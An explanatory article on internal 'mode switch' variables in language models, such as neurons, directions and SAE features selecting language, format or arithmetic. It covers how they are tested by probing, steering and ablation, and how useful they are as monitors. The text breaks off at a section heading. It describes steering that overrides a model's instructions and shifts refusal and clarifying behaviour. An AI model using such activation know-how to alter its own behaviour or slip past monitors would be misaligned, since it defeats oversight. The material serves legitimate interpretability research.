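# Internal switches that select a language model's mode of output, and their use as monitors

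## What a mode switch is and how one is tested

Large language models are neural networks that write text one small piece at a time. The same network can write in Spanish or English, in program code or prose, as a helpful assistant or as a character in a story. A *mode* is a broad kind of output, like these, that shapes many later words at once. A *mode switch* is a compact variable inside the network, sometimes a single number, whose value selects the mode. Researchers test whether a variable is a mode switch by reading it, changing its value and removing it while the model runs.

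A model could continue the prompt "How to sort a list of names:" in English ("Start by comparing the first two"), Spanish ("Primero, compara los dos primeros") or Python ("names.sort()"). Suppose one number inside the model determined whether it continued in English or Spanish. Raising only that number would then turn the English continuation into a Spanish one with the same advice about sorting. Another number might switch the output between prose and Python. It's also possible that no such number exists. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, lists the rival possibilities for language: a diffuse pattern across the whole network, or a bias that enters only at the last step, when the model picks its words.

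### Where such a variable could sit

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. For each token in the text, the model keeps a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The model has a stack of layers, and each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP layers process each token separately.

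A neuron is one unit of an MLP. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream (its pre-activation), applies a function that maps negative values to zero or close to it, and writes the result back. Some neurons have an obvious function. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes one that fires on the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. Many neurons, especially in early layers, respond to unrelated phrases.

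For that reason the search also covers directions. A direction is a vector of length one in the residual stream, and how far an activation lies along it is a single number. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that supplies many directions at once. It turns an activation x into a long list a = σ(W₁x + b₁), where the function σ leaves most entries at zero, and then rebuilds x as W₂a + b₂. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one "feature", and an SAE may have 16,000 features or more. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether the text is French, from the activations.

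### Four formulas

Let h be the residual-stream vector at one token and one layer, μ the average of h over a calibration set, and d a direction. The projection is

z = (h − μ) · d

and it gives the position of h along d, counted from the average. The commonest way to find d is the difference in means. The researcher averages h over Spanish texts, subtracts the average over English texts, and scales the result to length one:

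d = (μ_Spanish − μ_English) / |μ_Spanish − μ_English|

Steering adds a multiple of the direction, h′ = h + αd, which moves z by exactly α. Directional ablation takes the component along d out:

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d

After ablation, z is zero for every text, and everything at right angles to d is unchanged. Some authors leave μ out of the last formula, which can change the effect of ablation. If English texts sit at 8 along d and Spanish texts at 12, with equal numbers of each, ablation with μ puts every text at 10. Ablation without μ puts every text at 0, which is further out on the English side than any real English text, so it also shifts the texts toward English as it removes the difference between them.

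### The four tests

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) applies the tests to a single variable in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Jalal-Kamali gave the model 100 requests with a mildly objectionable slant, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. The model responded in one of two modes, answering 58 of the requests and asking a clarifying question about the other 42.

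The reading test checks whether the mode can be predicted from the variable on texts that were not used to fit it. A probe on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. The same kind of probe on Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model that did not write these replies, reached 0.72. Some requests are more ambiguous than others, and any competent model represents that, so only the margin above 0.72 can count as evidence about the large model's own choice, and perhaps not all of it.

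The pushing test checks whether steering produces the mode. Jalal-Kamali computed the difference in means at layer 40 of 80 on half of the requests and used it to steer on the other half. The share of clarifying questions was 0 percent at a steering strength α of −12, 40 percent at 0, and 86 percent at +12. A typical residual vector at that layer has a length of 12.1, so the strongest push was about as long as the activation.

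The removal test consists of removing the variable and checking whether the mode goes away. Ablating the direction cut clarifying questions from 21 of 50 to 9, and from 23 to 5 when the two halves were swapped. The model relies on this direction for most, but not all, of the behaviour.

The selectivity test checks whether changing the variable leaves content and other modes alone. The Llama experiment provides less evidence here, mainly that the text stayed fluent and on task at both extremes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use a stricter measure. They run the model on neutral sentences with and without the push and compute how far the two sets of next-token probabilities diverge. Gurnee and colleagues held single neurons at zero and found that prediction got worse in the neuron's own context, such as French text, but hardly anywhere else.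 Selectivity is still a matter of degree, because any push worsens prediction somewhat. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved for a simplified model that overall prediction error rises with α² when α is small, and they measured the same U-shaped error curve in real language models.

### Why passing one test does not mean passing another

Reading and pushing reward different things. A good reader cancels out noise: if some unrelated variable blurs the contrast between the classes, the best probe subtracts it. A push gains nothing from that subtraction. Sadeghi and Becker made this precise with a family of directions proportional to

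(Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the means of the two classes, Σ describes how texts of one class vary among themselves, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects heavily for that variation, and a very large λ gives back the plain difference in means. In three models the best readers told the classes apart almost perfectly (a random positive example outscored a random negative one 96 to 98 percent of the time), against 60 to 89 percent for the difference in means. For truthfulness, though, the strongly corrected direction moved the model's answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the difference in means did, at equal side effects. The gap was much smaller for sentiment, where the best probe steered about as well.

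Individual features show the same split between what a probe can read and what affects the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a truth probe for Google's Gemma 2 9B and listed the features it weights most. They separately listed the features that the model's True/False answer is most sensitive to. Removing features on both lists flipped 13 to 27 percent of answers. Removing the same number of features found only on the probe's list flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. In an extreme case, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a direction that revealed a true-or-false bit with perfect accuracy, although small pushes along it had no effect. The mismatch can be partly fixed. When *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a strong downstream effect, median accuracy fell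 only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent, and steering improved by a median of 17 percent in one model and 118 percent in another.

A successful push does not show that the model uses the variable, because steering may bypass the upstream computation that would normally produce the feature (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives an example in a toy network with three units. Unit A follows the input but connects to nothing. Unit B connects to the output but always stays at zero. Unit C follows the input and drives the output. The output is 2B + C, so when the input rises by 1, A, C and the output each rise by 1. Copying only the change along the diagonal between A and B into the network adds ½ to each of them, and the output again rises by 1, through a path the network never uses. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case from a real model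 in which changing one direction in an MLP cut the model's preference between two answers by 46.7 percent, while swapping the whole MLP activation had a much smaller effect.

The opposite error is just as easy to make, because a variable that affects the output can still fail the removal test when other variables carry the same information. In a preliminary check, *"Many Are My Names"* (2026), a study of persona features, found that ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour tied to it. Model size also affects the result. Zeroing one French neuron raised the prediction error on French text by 8 percent in the smallest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, which had about 12,000 neurons, but by 0.2 percent in the largest, which had about 524,000.

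### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream had only two coordinates, x and y, with an average of (0, 0). English contexts give h = (−2, −3) and Spanish contexts h = (2, 3). Later layers compute s = x + y and write Spanish if s is above zero. The candidate switch is x, so d = (1, 0).

| Intervention | h | z (reading of x) | s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English context, untouched | (−2, −3) | −2 | −5 | English |
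| Spanish context, untouched | (2, 3) | 2 | 5 | Spanish |
| Spanish context, x ablated | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 | Spanish |
| English context, α = 4 | (2, −3) | 2 | −1 | English |
| English context, α = 6 | (4, −3) | 4 | 1 | Spanish |

The variable x passes the reading test without error but fails the removal test, because y still indicates Spanish after x is removed. It passes the pushing test only at α = 6, which is larger than the natural gap of 4 between the languages along x. A steering strength means little without this comparison.

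The difference in means works better here. It points along (4, 6), or about (0.55, 0.83) when scaled to length one, and ablating it moves the Spanish state (2, 3) to (0, 0), where the model prefers neither language. Two redundant coordinates can thus form one compact direction. In a real network the second copy may arise in a later layer, so Jalal-Kamali removed the direction at all 80 layers, not just at layer 40. If later layers used only y, the language could still be read from x exactly as well as before, but changing x would not change the language.

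### The random direction

Adding any long vector to an activation disturbs the model and may change its output for reasons unrelated to the vector's direction. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) steered models toward the opposite yes-or-no answer and, as a control, in a direction at right angles to the probe's. The control also flipped a non-negligible share of answers, though fewer. A push along d therefore counts as evidence only to the extent that it has a larger effect than a push of the same length along a random direction r. In the 2,048-dimensional activation space of the models Srivastav used, r is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to d.

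As a control for removal, Jalal-Kamali ablated a random direction. The number of clarifying questions fell from 21 to 19 in one case and stayed at 23 in the other, although the wording changed in more than 80 percent of replies. The comparison somewhat favors the fitted direction, because an activation's component along a random direction in 8,192 dimensions is typically about one ninetieth of the activation's length, so ablating it probably removes much less. A stricter control would also match the length removed.

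### Switch or dial

A light switch has a threshold, unlike a dimmer, but the two are harder to tell apart inside a model because nearly everything looks like a threshold if pushed far enough. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say certain things, such as statements typical of a narcissist. Within a moderate range, the log-odds of an in-character answer changed linearly with steering strength. A linear change in log-odds is an S-curve in probability, which is flat, then steep, then flat again. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also found mostly S-shaped curves.

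The curve's shape therefore does little to distinguish a switch from a dial, and its steepness has to be compared with the variable's natural range. Going from 10 to 90 percent probability takes a change of about 4.4 in log-odds. If one unit of push adds 10 to the log-odds, that change takes 0.44 units, and if one unit adds 0.5, it takes 8.8. When the modes are naturally 4 units apart, the steep variable behaves as a switch and the shallow one as a dial. The threshold can also move. In experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, a prompt with more examples of the persona needed a smaller push.

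Averages can also hide thresholds. In the Llama experiment, the share of clarifying questions rose gradually, so the direction acts as a dial across a set of requests. But each reply either asked or answered, and the model always took its most probable next token, so the gradual rise may consist of separate requests switching from answering to asking at different strengths. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) suggests a possible source of such thresholds. Moving an activation step by step from one prompt's value to another's changed the output very little for long stretches and then a great deal at a boundary. These boundaries were sharper in larger models and grew sharper with training.

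The method of intervention can also make a gradual control act like a switch. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), raising one scaling factor had its full effect on the activations almost at once, while increasing the number of steered layers raised the effect smoothly.

### Recording or selecting

Text usually continues in the language it began in, so a variable that only records the input language also predicts the output language very well. On ordinary text, the reading test cannot distinguish it from a variable that selects the output language. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, make this distinction for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2. One feature activates on the word "primary", and steering strongly with it made the model write "school school school", as though the previous word had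 been "primary". Steering with another feature, which promotes the word "hair", produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Recording features dominated the early layers, selecting features dominated the late ones, and few features scored high as both kinds. Choosing features by their effect on the output, instead of by the text that activates them, made steering two to three times as effective.

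Prompts in which input and output differ can distinguish a variable that records the input's mode from one that selects the output's mode. Examples are a Spanish question with an instruction to answer in English, or an English request for a Python function. A recording variable matches the language or format of the question, while a selecting variable matches that of the answer and should take its value before the answer's first token appears.

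## How one neuron can switch a behaviour

The smallest variable that could act as a mode switch is a single neuron. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that track whole contexts in Pythia, a family of open language models, testing sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens of a text and searched for the neuron whose average best predicted what kind of text it was. They found neurons that fire almost only in French text, Go code or US Patent Office documents, and named them context neurons.

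Many features share neurons with unrelated features. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that a context gets its own neuron because it matters to so many predictions that interference from other features would be harmful. Such a neuron can distinguish identical tokens in different contexts, as the Go neuron does with the keyword "return". These neurons match human categories only loosely. Many of the code neurons stop firing inside comments, and the French neuron also fires on French names in text that isn't French.

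Attention layers have to supply a context neuron with information about the rest of the text. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, worked out how this happens in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Six attention heads there spread their attention thinly over a long stretch of the preceding text. Their combined effect on a neuron's pre-activation is close to a weighted sum,

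p₁c(x₁) + p₂c(x₂) + … + pₙc(xₙ)

where xᵢ is the token at position i, the weight pᵢ depends on the position, and c(xᵢ) is a roughly fixed contribution from that token. For neuron 704, "colour", "favour" and "London" contribute positively, while "color", "favor" and "Texas" contribute negatively. The sum shows whether the text is in Commonwealth or American English, and no single word settles it. Gibson found hundreds of context-sensitive neurons this way, using only the model's weights and one sample text.

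### Redundancy in larger models

The damage from zeroing one French neuron fell from 8 percent in the smallest Pythia model to 0.2 percent in the largest, a 40-fold drop, while the number of neurons grew about 44-fold. A single neuron's influence thus fell roughly in proportion to its share of the network.

Several things could explain this. The larger model may have more neurons that respond to French, so that the rest make up for the missing one. It may also have divided the task among more specialised neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest, for example, that a small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and people shouting on the internet. Or the larger model may be better at predicting French from the neighbouring words, without using any summary of which language the text is in. The ablation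 result fits all three explanations, and it rests on one neuron in each model. In all three cases, removing a single neuron from a large model will tend to have little effect, even if that neuron tracks the mode perfectly.

### A German neuron and the neurons that depend on it

In the smallest Pythia model, a single neuron's effects are large enough to trace. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, collected 10,000 activations of every neuron on German text from the European Parliament and 10,000 on English text. For each neuron, they fitted a threshold to separate German from English on 16,000 of these values and tested it on the other 4,000. Neuron 669 in layer 3 (L3N669) did best, with an F1 score of 0.97. F1 has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of tokens labelled German that are German) with recall (the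 share of German tokens that are labelled German).

Quirke and colleagues removed the neuron by fixing its activation at its average value on English text, which raised the prediction error on German text by more than 10 percent. The neuron affects the output both directly, by contributing to the final token scores, and indirectly, through later layers. To separate these effects, they ran the model twice. They first stored the outputs of all later layers during a normal run. Then they removed the neuron but put the stored outputs back, so that only its direct contribution was missing. Reversing the procedure isolated the indirect effect.

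Along the direct path, L3N669 raises the scores of common German tokens and leaves those of common English tokens almost unchanged. Along the indirect path, it lets neurons in later layers complete three-token sequences common in German. These later neurons respond to the start of a sequence and raise the score of its last token, but only if L3N669 is active. A neuron can implement this condition by addition. Suppose the start of a sequence adds 3 to a later neuron's pre-activation, L3N669 adds 2, and a fixed bias subtracts 4. In German text containing the start of the sequence, the total is 1 and the neuron fires. It doesn't fire if the same start appears in English text, where the total is −1, or if German text lacks it, where the total is −2.

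Quirke and colleagues studied 189 sequences, chosen because they depend on the neuron L3N669. Removing the neuron more than doubled the prediction error on these sequences, almost entirely through the indirect path. Because of how the sequences were chosen, this increase is not representative of German sequences in general.

The model developed this dependence during training. Pythia's developers published copies of the model saved at many points in training, called checkpoints. Around checkpoint 10, the model learned to separate German from English and to complete the German sequences, but the two abilities were independent. By checkpoint 13 the neuron already had an F1 score of 0.9, yet at checkpoint 20 removing it raised the error on German text by only 0.4 percent. That increase grew to more than 10 percent by checkpoint 100. The neuron therefore passed the reading test long before the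 removal test. The model became hardly any better at completing the sequences as it came to depend on the neuron. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the dependence stops the later neurons from firing by mistake in other languages.

In total, 229 neurons separated German from English with an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Most of them lost this ability within a few checkpoints, and removing them had no noticeable effect on the model's predictions in either language. A German neuron chosen by its score alone would probably have been one that the model hardly used.

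### Two neurons that change the output

The German experiments removed a neuron while the model was processing text that was already German. Activating a neuron in a context that calls for one mode and getting the other would be stronger evidence of a switch. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, did this with larger models. To find candidates, Liu ran a model on contrasting prompts, ranked neurons by how much their activations differed, and then changed the activations of the top ones to see how the output was affected.

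In Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, pushing neuron 347 of layer 25 turned English answers into Chinese on 12 of 12 prompts. This happened even when the prompt told the model to answer only in English. As a control, Liu pushed ten random neurons from the same layer, matched for how strongly they write into the residual stream, and the model kept writing fluent English with all ten. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of neurons in the layer that cause the switch extends up to 28 percent.

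The second neuron, number 13312 in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, turns addition into multiplication. Given a prompt such as "7 + 5 =", the model answers 35. This is the correct product, so the neuron changes which operation the model carries out, while the rest of the network still does the calculation. The switch also worked when earlier examples in the prompt showed addition.

The language neuron acts sooner than the arithmetic neuron. Pushing the language neuron at moderate strength changed the first token. With the arithmetic neuron, the product did not appear within the first six tokens on any prompt, but it appeared by the eighth. Pushing harder did not make it appear sooner.

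They also differ in what happened after Liu stopped pushing. The arithmetic mostly went back to addition, with 8 to 33 percent of prompts still giving the product, but the language stayed Chinese in 83 to 100 percent of cases. Once the model has some Chinese text in front of it, that text is enough to keep it writing Chinese. When Liu supplied a Chinese opening without pushing, the model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none of 12 with its usual opening. The neuron could therefore be back at its ordinary value while the model is still writing Chinese.

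Both results come from pushing, so they leave open whether Qwen3-4B relies on neuron 347 when it answers a question in Chinese.

### The dose window

Pushing a neuron too little has no effect, while pushing it too far makes the text break down into repetition. Liu describes the range in between with one formula.

A neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector v to the residual stream, so pushing the neuron amounts to steering along v. Let r be the residual vector before the push and t the dose, meaning the amount added to the neuron's activation. The new vector is

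r′ = r + tv

Later layers rescale the residual vector to a standard length before they use it, so only the direction of r′ affects what they compute. Liu measures this direction by the cosine of the angle θ between r′ and v. A cosine of 0 means the two vectors are at right angles, and a cosine of 1 means they point in the same direction.

Before the push, r and v are nearly at right angles for almost all neurons. The push then forms a right-angled triangle with sides |r| and t|v|, and by Pythagoras the length of r′ is √(|r|² + t²|v|²). The part of r′ that lies along v has length t|v|, so

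cos θ = t|v| / √(|r|² + t²|v|²)

Dividing top and bottom by |r|, and writing g = t|v|/|r| for the dose relative to the residual stream, gives

cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

Liu measured cos θ at a range of doses in six models, and the formula matched the measurements to two decimal places. Solving the formula for g gives the dose that produces a given cos θ, g = cos θ / √(1 − cos² θ).

The language neuron changed the output language at a cosine of about 0.32, and the text collapsed at about 0.84. The dose g is the length of the push divided by the length of the residual vector. The language changes at g = 0.32/√(1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.34, and the text collapses at g = 0.84/√(1 − 0.71) ≈ 1.55.

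| Relative dose g | cos θ | Rotation toward v | Output with the language neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0° | English |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 6° | English |
| 0.34 | 0.32 | 19° | Switches to Chinese |
| 1.00 | 0.71 | 45° | Chinese |
| 1.55 | 0.84 | 57° | Collapses into repetition |
| 3.00 | 0.95 | 72° | Collapsed |

For a neuron with |v| = 2 in a layer where |r| = 100, the flip would come at t ≈ 17 and the collapse at t ≈ 77. If |r| were 10, they would come at about 1.7 and 7.7. A researcher who pushed every neuron by t = 20 would find a working switch in the layer with |r| = 100 but only broken text in the layer with |r| = 10. The length of the residual vector varies about tenfold across the layers of one model, so experiments that use the same t for every neuron can easily misclassify neurons.

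The lower edge of the window depends on how many tokens the model generates, so a single number is only approximate. At a cosine of 0.20, it took 96 tokens for the output to switch to Chinese on half of the prompts. At 0.28, half switched on the first token. Below about 0.18, the output never switched.

The window also measures the push against the residual stream, not the neuron's natural range. On generic text, the neurons Liu selected mostly have a cosine near zero, so their ordinary activity makes up very little of the residual vector. A cosine of 0.3 is far above that. The neuron may fire harder in contexts that call for Chinese, but the formula alone doesn't show whether the neuron ever comes near the flipping point without intervention.

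### Why gradient rankings miss these neurons

Researchers often look for important neurons by computing a gradient. For each neuron, the gradient gives the rate at which some score, such as the preference for Chinese over English, would change if the neuron's activation changed very slightly. They then examine the neurons with the largest values.

This works badly if a neuron does almost nothing at small doses and a lot at larger ones. Suppose the preference for Chinese over English depends on c = cos θ as

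M(c) = −4 + ac + ½bc²

and the model writes Chinese when M is above zero. One neuron has a = 0.1 and b = 90. At c = 0.3 its score is −4 + 0.03 + 4.05, which is just above zero, so it changes the language well before the text collapses. Another neuron has a = 5 and b = 0, and reaches zero only at c = 0.8, about where the text falls apart. The gradient at c = 0 is simply a, so the useless neuron ranks 50 times higher than the useful one.

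Liu found this pattern in real models. The language neuron was in the bottom few percent of the gradient ranking. In a pool of 61 neurons, the arithmetic neuron ranked last by gradient and first by curvature, the quantity b in the example. Liu's explanation is that such a neuron typically writes in a direction that does not directly make the final layers favour either behaviour. The layers in between must first amplify the disturbance, which they do only once it is large enough. The arithmetic neuron is a partial exception, since its vector does lie along the relevant direction. A simpler explanation for its low gradient is that its effect takes about eight tokens to appear, so a gradient computed on the next token cannot capture it.

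The gradient favours the wrong neurons for a second reason. Within a layer, each unit of activation moves the residual vector further if the neuron has a longer v, so that neuron tends to get a larger gradient, but it also reaches the collapse point at a smaller dose.

Ranking neurons by curvature does not fix the blind spot. When Liu scanned 200 neurons for high curvature, the top candidates in Qwen had no effect on the choice of operation. The quadratic formula also failed to predict where real neurons flip, so it explains the blind spot but little else. Liu tested only gradients of the next token's score. Other attribution methods, such as those that add up gradients along the whole path of a push, might do better.

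### Can the window be predicted?

The theory would predict little if the edges of the window were measured only after pushing a neuron, so Liu made predictions for 15 neurons before pushing them. Liu estimated the collapse point from the model's weights and one run on generic text, and the flipping point from the typical value for that kind of behaviour. Liu predicted that a neuron would have a working window if its flipping point was lower than its collapse point. All 15 neurons affect whether a model refuses a request, a decision that shifts more gradually than the choice of language or arithmetic operation.

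Liu's predictions about whether a neuron would have a window were right for 11 of the 15 neurons. Ten of the 15 had a window, so predicting one every time would have been right for 10, and the result is almost no evidence for the theory. Liu gained two correct answers over that baseline by predicting that two neurons in Google's Gemma 3 would have no window, and lost one by wrongly predicting the same for a Llama neuron.

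The predicted collapse points are more informative. They missed the measured ones by 0.14 on average, with measured values ranging from 0.09 to 0.87. Guessing 0.75 for every neuron, the best constant in hindsight, would have missed by 0.20. The error was only about 0.07 in the first four fifths of the layers. The flipping points were much harder to predict. Liu had assumed 0.45 for most neurons, but the measured values ranged from 0.22 to 0.70. The theory can therefore predict roughly how hard a neuron can be pushed before the text breaks, but not whether the behaviour will flip before then.

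The collapse point also depends on the type of model. Liu pushed 24 random neurons in each of several models. In five models from the Qwen and Llama families, the text collapsed at an average relative dose between 1.37 and 1.65. In Gemma 3 4B it collapsed at 0.31, or a cosine of 0.30, which is about where the language neuron in Qwen begins to work. Nearly all of the length of Gemma's residual vector lies along one dimension, so a push that is small relative to the whole vector can still outweigh everything in the other dimensions. Gemma also rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream. In Liu's tests, no setting of a Gemma neuron's own activation took the cosine above 0.19, so a language neuron that needs as strong a push as Qwen's would not work in Gemma.

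### How common single-neuron switches are

Liu looked for two other switches and found neither. The first would have turned a prose answer into JSON, a structured data format. Liu scanned 1,200 neurons in Llama and found none that did this. Liu then scored 57,344 neurons by how much they raised the probability of an opening brace, and let the model write with the highest-scoring ones. Many produced a brace, but the best produced valid JSON on only one prompt in four. The model could write JSON, since asking for it worked on all six prompts. Liu also searched for a neuron that reverses the direction of sorting, without success. The few descending lists came from prompts whose first number was already the largest, and many different neurons produced them.

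Two of the four behaviours therefore had a single-neuron switch. Broad formats like JSON may depend on many neurons, or on a single neuron that Liu's searches missed.

A much larger experiment points to the opposite problem, that some changes of mode are too easy to produce. The website *Neuron Persona Library* records Qwen3-8B's answers to "Who are you?" when each of the model's 442,368 MLP neurons was pushed, one at a time, first up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4 percent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it said it was a smallpox virus when neuron 271 of layer 7 was pushed up. The pushes were between 0.5 and 1.25 times the typical length of the residual vector. This corresponds to cosines of 0.45 to 0.78, which is inside the window that Liu measured for language.

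A strong push in many directions probably displaces Qwen3-8B's usual answer, and the model then gives a nearby one instead, since it is unlikely to contain tens of thousands of dedicated identity switches. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies change when the only difference is which other prompts the computer processes at the same time, although 536 of 580 clear personas reappeared in three such reruns. All the replies are to one question, and a language model assigned the labels without human checks. Still, the result weakens any argument that a neuron is the switch for a mode because pushing it changed the mode. Liu's language neuron has better support because random neurons in its layer did not have the same effect, and because it worked across prompts.

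### Do neurons have one job?

For most of the past decade, neurons with one clear function seemed to be exceptions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. It gave the example of a neuron in an image model that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more features to represent than neurons, so it stores each feature as a combination of several neurons that also serve other features. In the early layers of a Pythia model, for example, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each fired on "social security" but also on many unrelated phrases, some of which activated them more strongly. The sum of the three neurons' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. On this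 view, context neurons are a special case, and researchers need sparse autoencoders to recover most other features.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped first describe the circuit behind the theory of superposition. That circuit seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons, so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. In language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others, and each sign is called a "pole". Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

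Cammarata argues that many apparent mixtures are neurons that grew from one concept into adjacent ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on researchers' judgement about what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to ignore. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines.

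In a companion paper from the same company, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks of neurons. Zeroing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen blocks raised the prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Short written descriptions of neurons were good enough to distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Most neurons had a single or dominant function, though some mixed unrelated ones.

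Anthropic researchers have since moved in the same direction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. They estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on texts about two unrelated subjects, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, but it adds the same token, "John", for both.

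The disagreement is thus partly about whether to count a neuron's effects on the output or the kinds of situation in which it fires. Steering requires a neuron to have one effect, while monitoring requires it to fire in only one kind of situation, so the "John" neuron would be a poor detector of Bible passages. Consistent with this distinction, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, single neurons beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

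Gurnee and colleagues point out that a neuron that seems to respond only to French might also respond to inputs too rare to appear in a random sample of text. An audit that finds a high percentage of single-job neurons is therefore weak evidence of how those neurons behave on unusual text, where a monitor may be needed most.

The claim that only a few neurons matter at a time is also disputed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) support it in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, where they found that descriptions of a model's computation can be as sparse in terms of neurons as in terms of autoencoder features. But inneratom-ai (2026) challenges it in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which measures how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in prediction error within the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell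 from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the share rises from 7.8 to about 18 percent when the count includes a block of neurons that processes every token.

Those numbers are compatible with neurons that each have one clear function. A model can have a neuron specific to French and still predict French almost as well without it, because it uses many other neurons on the same token. Shone and Dunlap found something similar for facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact. In large models, directions and features that combine many neurons are therefore more promising candidates for a variable that the model relies on.

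## Which language the model writes in

The output language is the best-studied mode. Translations give researchers texts that differ in language but barely in content, and a program can check which language a model has written in. Liu's experiment with a language neuron showed that strongly changing the neuron's activation can change the output language, but not that the model normally uses that neuron to choose the language. Experiments with features and directions, which combine many neurons, come closer to showing what the model uses.

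### Features that respond to one language

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B on the same sentences in ten languages. They gave each feature s a score for each language L:

ν(s, L) = μ(s, L) − γ(s, L)

Here μ is the feature's mean activation on text in L, and γ is the average of its mean activations in the other nine languages. For most languages, one feature scored far above the rest. For example, a feature in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B has a high mean activation on Chinese and a very low one on the other nine languages.

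A feature that responds to two languages can also score highly. Suppose its mean activation is 6 on Spanish, 6 on French and 0 on the other eight languages. Its Spanish and French scores are both 6 − 6/9, or about 5.3. This happens in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, where the second-ranked French feature is also one of the top two Spanish features.

A high score could mean only that a feature detects words of that language. To check this, Deng and colleagues took sentences that end in a noun and replaced the noun with its translation. The Spanish feature hardly responds to a French or Korean noun on its own. It responds more strongly when the same noun follows a Spanish beginning, though still less than to a Spanish noun. The French and Korean features respond less to nouns in their own languages when those nouns follow a Spanish beginning. Both effects are larger in deeper layers, and larger for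 French than for Korean. With only five sentences per language, the exact sizes are unreliable, but a feature's response clearly depends on the surrounding text as well as on the word.

That still doesn't show whether the feature records the language of the text so far or selects the language of the next word, since both are Spanish here.

It is easy to identify the language of a text from a model's activations at any depth. Earlier work had placed language information mainly in the first and last layers, with language-neutral layers between them. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, tested this on Llama 3.2 1B with 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. They averaged the activations over each sentence and checked which language's overall average was closest. This identified the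 correct language for 98 to 99 percent of sentences at layers 1, 8 and 16, the first, middle and last.

Martins and Dunn also tested 70 strings, adapted from news sources, that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). In most layers these fell between the two languages, and from layer 4 onward they moved closer to Spanish. A text's position therefore reflects how strongly its words indicate one language. But an average over all the tokens of a sentence describes text that is already there, so it can't show which layers the model uses to decide what language to write next.

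### Pushing toward another language

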